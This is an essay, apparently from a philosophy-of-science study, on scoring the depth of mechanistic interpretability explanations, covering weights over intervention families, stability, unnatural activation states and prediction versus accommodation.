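In the randomNum example, Hitchcock and Woodward would call the rule about names deeper than the list of four results, and the rule would also score higher on a test with new names. The basic argument for the measure is that depth, in their sense, means answering what-if questions correctly, and the test counts correct answers to such questions.

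The philosopher David Lewis holds that to explain an event is to give information about its causes. Hitchcock and Woodward reply that "c caused e" answers only the question of what would have happened without c. A list of the attention heads whose removal harms a behaviour likewise answers only that question for each head. A score over many kinds of intervention can distinguish such a list from an account of how the heads work together.

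Merely covering more systems doesn't make an explanation deeper, and it doesn't raise the score either. If someone joined Galileo's law of falling bodies to the gas law, the combined law would score the same as Galileo's law alone on a test that intervenes on falling stones.

The trouble starts when we turn this idea into a number.

### Weights

There is no end to the what-if questions about a network, so any average needs weights. In an invented example, two explanations of a 26-head circuit have these scores:

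| Explanation | Patching one head | Patching two heads |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.80 |

If single patches have weight w, A averages 0.95w + 0.40(1 − w) and B averages 0.85w + 0.80(1 − w). A is ahead only if 0.10w > 0.40(1 − w), that is, if single patches have more than 80% of the weight.

No choice of weights is neutral. If we count every set of heads once, the 26 single heads get 7% of the weight and the 325 pairs get the rest, and B wins by 0.80 to 0.44. If we count each family once, B wins by 0.825 to 0.675. But someone might divide the single patches into five families, according to what replaces the head's output. Single patches would then get five-sixths of the weight. If A and B kept their earlier single-patch scores in all five families, A would win by 0.858 to 0.842, even though neither explanation had changed.

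Counting is even harder when values are continuous, because values spread evenly over an activation's strength are not spread evenly over its logarithm. Azhar and Loeb face this problem in *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth* (2020), which proposes a formula for depth in physics. They measure ranges of values by ordinary distance, for what they say are largely practical reasons.

The best reply is that we can often do without weights. If B had scored 0.96 on single patches, it would have been ahead on both families and won under any weights. Hitchcock and Woodward's clearest case of greater depth is similar, since one explanation's range contains the other's. When neither explanation is ahead everywhere, we can choose weights to suit our purpose. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) suggest that steering a model may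 require finding only the group of dimensions that holds a concept, while editing a piece of knowledge requires separating the individual dimensions. Someone who wants to edit should therefore give more weight to interventions that test this separation.

With weights chosen this way, the score measures depth only relative to a purpose, and many people want "depth" to mean more than that. But alongside the average, a researcher can report a result that holds for any purpose, such as "A is better only if single patches get more than 80% of the weight."

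### Width and accuracy in one percentage

Two explanations can both score 80% for different reasons. In a test where 80% of the cases are single patches and the rest are joint patches, one explanation might be right about every single patch and wrong about every joint patch, while another might be right 80% of the time on both. The first is completely reliable, but only for single patches, whereas the second covers both kinds and is unreliable on each. A user can't tell from the score alone which of these explanations they have.

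One remedy is to set a standard of accuracy first and then record the interventions for which an explanation meets it, but the choice of standard can change which explanation has the wider range. At 0.75, B meets the standard on both families of interventions and A on only one. At 0.90, A still meets it on one family but B meets it on neither, so A has the wider range. Hitchcock and Woodward require a generalisation to be approximately right within its range, but they don't give a general rule for how close it must be.

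A graph of accuracy against intervention strength would avoid the need to choose a single score. For Asiaee's pruned digit network, the separate scores for swapping a tenth of the units and swapping half of them show far more about range than their average would.

### How stable the outcome is

Azhar and Loeb's formula measures a different kind of width. They ask how far the inputs can change before the outcome changes much. For each parameter, they compare all the values it could have with the values that leave the outcome about the same:

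G = log₁₀(possible range / range with about the same outcome)

depth = 1 / [(1 + G₁)(1 + G₂) … (1 + Gₙ)]

Suppose a single parameter could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and the outcome stays the same while the parameter is between 40 and 50. Then G is 1 and the depth is 1/2. If the outcome stays the same only over an interval of width 0.1, G is 3 and the depth is 1/4.

Azhar and Loeb's main example is why space is flat, as far as astronomers can measure. According to their equations, flat space in the big-bang model of the early 1970s required the density one second after the start to be right to about one part in two billion billion. If the density could have been anything up to ten times the required value, the depth is about 0.05. Adding inflation, a brief period of extremely fast expansion, lets a far wider range of starting densities lead to flat space, so the depth is much greater. Azhar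 and Loeb argue that range of invariance misses this advantage because it concerns whether the generalisation holds under changes, not whether the outcome does.

In the extreme case where nothing in an explanation affects the outcome, the formula gives the explanation the maximum depth of 1. But Hitchcock and Woodward wouldn't count it as an explanation at all, because they require at least one intervention that changes the outcome.

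Stability seems less useful for ranking explanations of a single trained network. GPT-2 small keeps most of its logit difference when its Name Movers are removed, and every correct account of the network has to include this fact. Stability matters more for explaining why a network has a certain circuit. An explanation that depends on one lucky random seed is shallow in Azhar and Loeb's sense, whereas one that works for almost any seed is deep. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size even though different components carried it out, which interventions on one finished network can't reveal.

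The formula also depends heavily on what counts as "about the same". In one test, Azhar and Loeb drew numbers from a known distribution and explained their averages with either the correct one-parameter distribution or a two-parameter one. With 10,000 numbers, the correct explanation had a depth of 0.36 and the other had 0.11. But the depth of the same correct explanation fell from 0.58 with 100 numbers to 0.22 with 10 million, because a larger sample leaves a smaller margin of error.

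### A complete copy

In Azhar and Loeb's formula, adding a parameter can lower the depth but never raise it, other things being equal. Scores on held-out interventions don't penalise extra parameters, so a complete copy of the network scores highest. The copy correctly predicts the effect of every intervention but doesn't help anyone understand the behaviour.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers already have this complete low-level knowledge of the networks they study but lack a shorter description that captures the regularities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation to match the network's intermediate activations, not only its outputs. A copy of the network does this perfectly too, so only the demand for compression excludes it. Compression isn't enough either because, as they note,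 a zip file is shorter than the original file but not obviously easier to understand.

Hitchcock and Woodward's account suggests that a limit on size belongs to some virtue other than depth, since adding variables can make an explanation deeper. On their account, the copy is as deep as an explanation of the network's behaviour can be, and its fault is that nobody can follow it. Some philosophers will see this as a reason to reject the account. But Hitchcock and Woodward were willing to treat accuracy as a virtue separate from depth, and intelligibility can be another.

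If an evaluator subtracts a size penalty from the accuracy score, a reader can't tell whether a low result means the explanation is wrong or just long. It is clearer to compare explanations of the same size, or to plot accuracy against size, as Mueller and colleagues do for circuits. Size is still only a rough measure of intelligibility, because a small predictor can be opaque. Giving the explanation to an observer tests intelligibility more directly.

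### States the network never reaches

Many interventions put a network into a state that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose that two activations, plotted against each other, always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. If an experimenter combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. The network produces each of these values naturally, but never both at once. The same thing eventually happens with almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

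In Grant and colleagues' experiments, three common methods all moved activations away from their natural distribution. Some published experiments go much further and multiply a feature by up to 15. A critic can fairly ask why predicting what the network does in such a state should count towards explaining its normal behaviour.

Woodward's conditions for an intervention restrict how an experimenter sets a variable, but they allow values that the system would not reach on its own. Even overwriting an activation with an enormous number meets the conditions, because every later effect runs through that activation.

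Whether a patch is a proper intervention is less clear when the variable is more abstract. Hitchcock and Woodward describe someone who waters a plant with a high-pressure hose. This isn't an intervention on the amount of water, because the jet also affects the plant's height by damaging the plant. Similarly, a patch meant to change a noun's gender might also activate parts of the network unrelated to gender. It would then be a proper intervention on the activations but not on gender.

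If the evaluator describes such a case as a failed intervention, the result is thrown out, but if the evaluator describes it as a real intervention under which the generalisation breaks, it counts as an error. The choice therefore matters a good deal for a score, though Hitchcock and Woodward say that little depends on which description we use.

Grant and colleagues divide unnatural states into harmless and pernicious ones, depending on the claim being tested. For a claim about the output, the unnatural part of an activation is harmless if later layers ignore it. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. This can raise a score as well as lower it, because the hidden pathway may happen to produce the output that the explanation predicts.

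In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers can detect when an intervention succeeds through a hidden pathway. They planted such pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to models with 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary prompts in the experiment. After an intervention succeeded, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see whether the success had depended on them.

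Discarding activations far from natural ones didn't filter out the successes that relied on a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures had AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing, because those successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were.

A second method repeats the intervention while keeping each neuron later in the network within the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. The AUC was 0.82 or higher when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. When only the combination of neurons was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

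Searches for an alignment are especially likely to find such pathways. When Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on the altered models, 81% to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task came mainly from planted pathways of the more visible kinds. In the unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, by contrast, at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their normal range. The figure for Qwen2.5-7B, also unaltered, was about 30% on subject–verb agreement, but the researchers had deliberately kept that search away from the genuine signal. The check can miss unusual combinations of neurons, so these figures don't rule out other hidden pathways.

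I would not exclude artificial states altogether, because hidden pathways are part of the network and an explanation that predicts their effects covers more cases.

Anyone who steers a model by pushing its activations beyond their usual values needs to know the effects of doing so, but someone studying how the model handles ordinary prompts may not. Evaluators can serve both by giving these interventions a separate score.

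### Why withheld results should count for more

A circuit agrees with an experimental result equally well whether researchers saw the result before or after they proposed the circuit. Philosophers call the first case accommodation and the second prediction, and they disagree about whether the difference matters.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already known, is worse than prediction only when the method fails to guard against overfitting. Real data contain errors, so a theory that fits them perfectly has probably fitted the errors too. In a passage that Votsis quotes in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, they write that "accommodation is easy" because some hypothesis will always fit the data afterwards.

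One guard is a formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

score = log-probability of the data under the best-fitting version − number of adjustable parameters

Suppose a model with 3 parameters has a log-probability of −120, and one with 20 parameters has −110. The second fits better, but subtracting the number of parameters gives scores of −123 and −130, so we should expect the first to predict better.

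Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists. Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before building hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* explains that Penny's success adds nothing if both arrive at the same theory, or if we can calculate and compare the theories' Akaike scores. If we don't know the theories or how the scientists built them, her success is evidence that she didn't overfit.

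Accommodation can be sound. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, repeat the example of Marsha, who measures her desk at 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She doesn't need to predict the width first. They also think the overfitting argument covers the step from data to a pattern, but not the step from a pattern to a theory. For a circuit, the argument would apply more directly to a formula for the heads' effects than to a claim about what the heads do.

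Unlike Hitchcock and Sober's cases, networks give results with almost no noise, so an explanation that fits them exactly could be right. But a formula can also fit noiseless results exactly and fail everywhere else, as the altered version of Galileo's law does. Counting parameters may not reveal whether an explanation will fail on new data. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses models that fit noisy training data exactly and still predict new data well, which statisticians call benign overfitting. When we can't judge from the form of an alignment map how well it will predict, we have to test it on new cases.

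According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Deborah Mayo instead emphasizes whether a test is severe, meaning that a false hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it. Someone who calculates a class average from every student's exam score has fitted the answer to the data, but a wrong average could hardly have passed. A wrong explanation of Geiger and colleagues' shape-comparing network could hardly have passed either, because the researchers tried every joint interchange. Withholding some of them would have added nothing to what they knew about that family of interchanges.

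A test on withheld interventions can also be very weak. For example, new patches to single heads are a poor way to detect interactions between heads. Withholding interventions helps only if some of them would expose a wrong explanation.

Accommodation may even have an advantage over prediction. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that scientists are less likely to have manipulated data they accommodated than data they predicted. Anyone who has announced a prediction has a reason to want it confirmed. Manipulation is a small worry for models with public weights, because other people can rerun the interventions, but a larger one for models that only their developer can run.

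### One score or several

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state, with every claim about a network, the quantity they measured, the interventions they allowed, and the explanations that their evidence can't tell apart. They illustrate the last of these with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them. Similarly, the single-head score can't separate explanation A from any rival that differs from it only on joint patches.

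In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. A typical paper shows that patching some components changes the output and then calls them "the" circuit, although other components might have the same effect. The estimate of half depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely.

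They are also cautious about claims that concern a single prompt, such as which change would have made a model refuse a particular harmful request. That seems too cautious when the claim names an exact change to the activations, because an experimenter can rerun the prompt with that change. Caution is reasonable for a claim like "the model would have refused if it had recognised the danger", because perhaps nobody knows which activations to change.

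If each claim has to match its interventions, one average over all of them is a poor summary. The alternative is a profile, with a separate score for each family. Here is one for explanations A and B, again with invented numbers, and with a third family and a baseline that always predicts no change:

| Family | A | B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching one head | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Patching two heads | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
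| Activations outside the normal range | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Explanation A predicts the effects of single patches better than explanation B does. On joint patches, A does worse than predicting no change, which its average score would hide. Neither explanation predicts well outside the normal range, so B's small lead there is not a strong reason to prefer it.

Averaging over families of interventions would have hidden the main finding of one neuroscience experiment. Hu and colleagues describe how researchers briefly silenced a region of the mouse brain that prepares movements. The region's activity soon recovered when they silenced it in one half of the brain, but when they silenced it in both halves, it didn't recover before the end of the delay in which the mouse was preparing to move. The difference showed that each half can restore the other's activity.

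Researchers who report a profile can choose intervention families on which their explanation scores well, so someone else should choose the families, or the researchers should commit to a list before testing. A program that searches for circuits also needs a single number to maximise, which is hard to get from a profile without averaging its scores with stated weights.

Comparing profiles also often produces no clear winner, because neither explanation scores higher on every family. If two explanations were equally likely to be ahead on each family, independently of the other families, one of them would be ahead on all three a quarter of the time, and on all six of a longer list only 3% of the time. Scores on different families usually rise and fall together, so clear winners should be more common than that. Hitchcock and Woodward's account doesn't require a ranking when there is no clear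 winner, since they never claimed that every pair of explanations can be ranked by depth.
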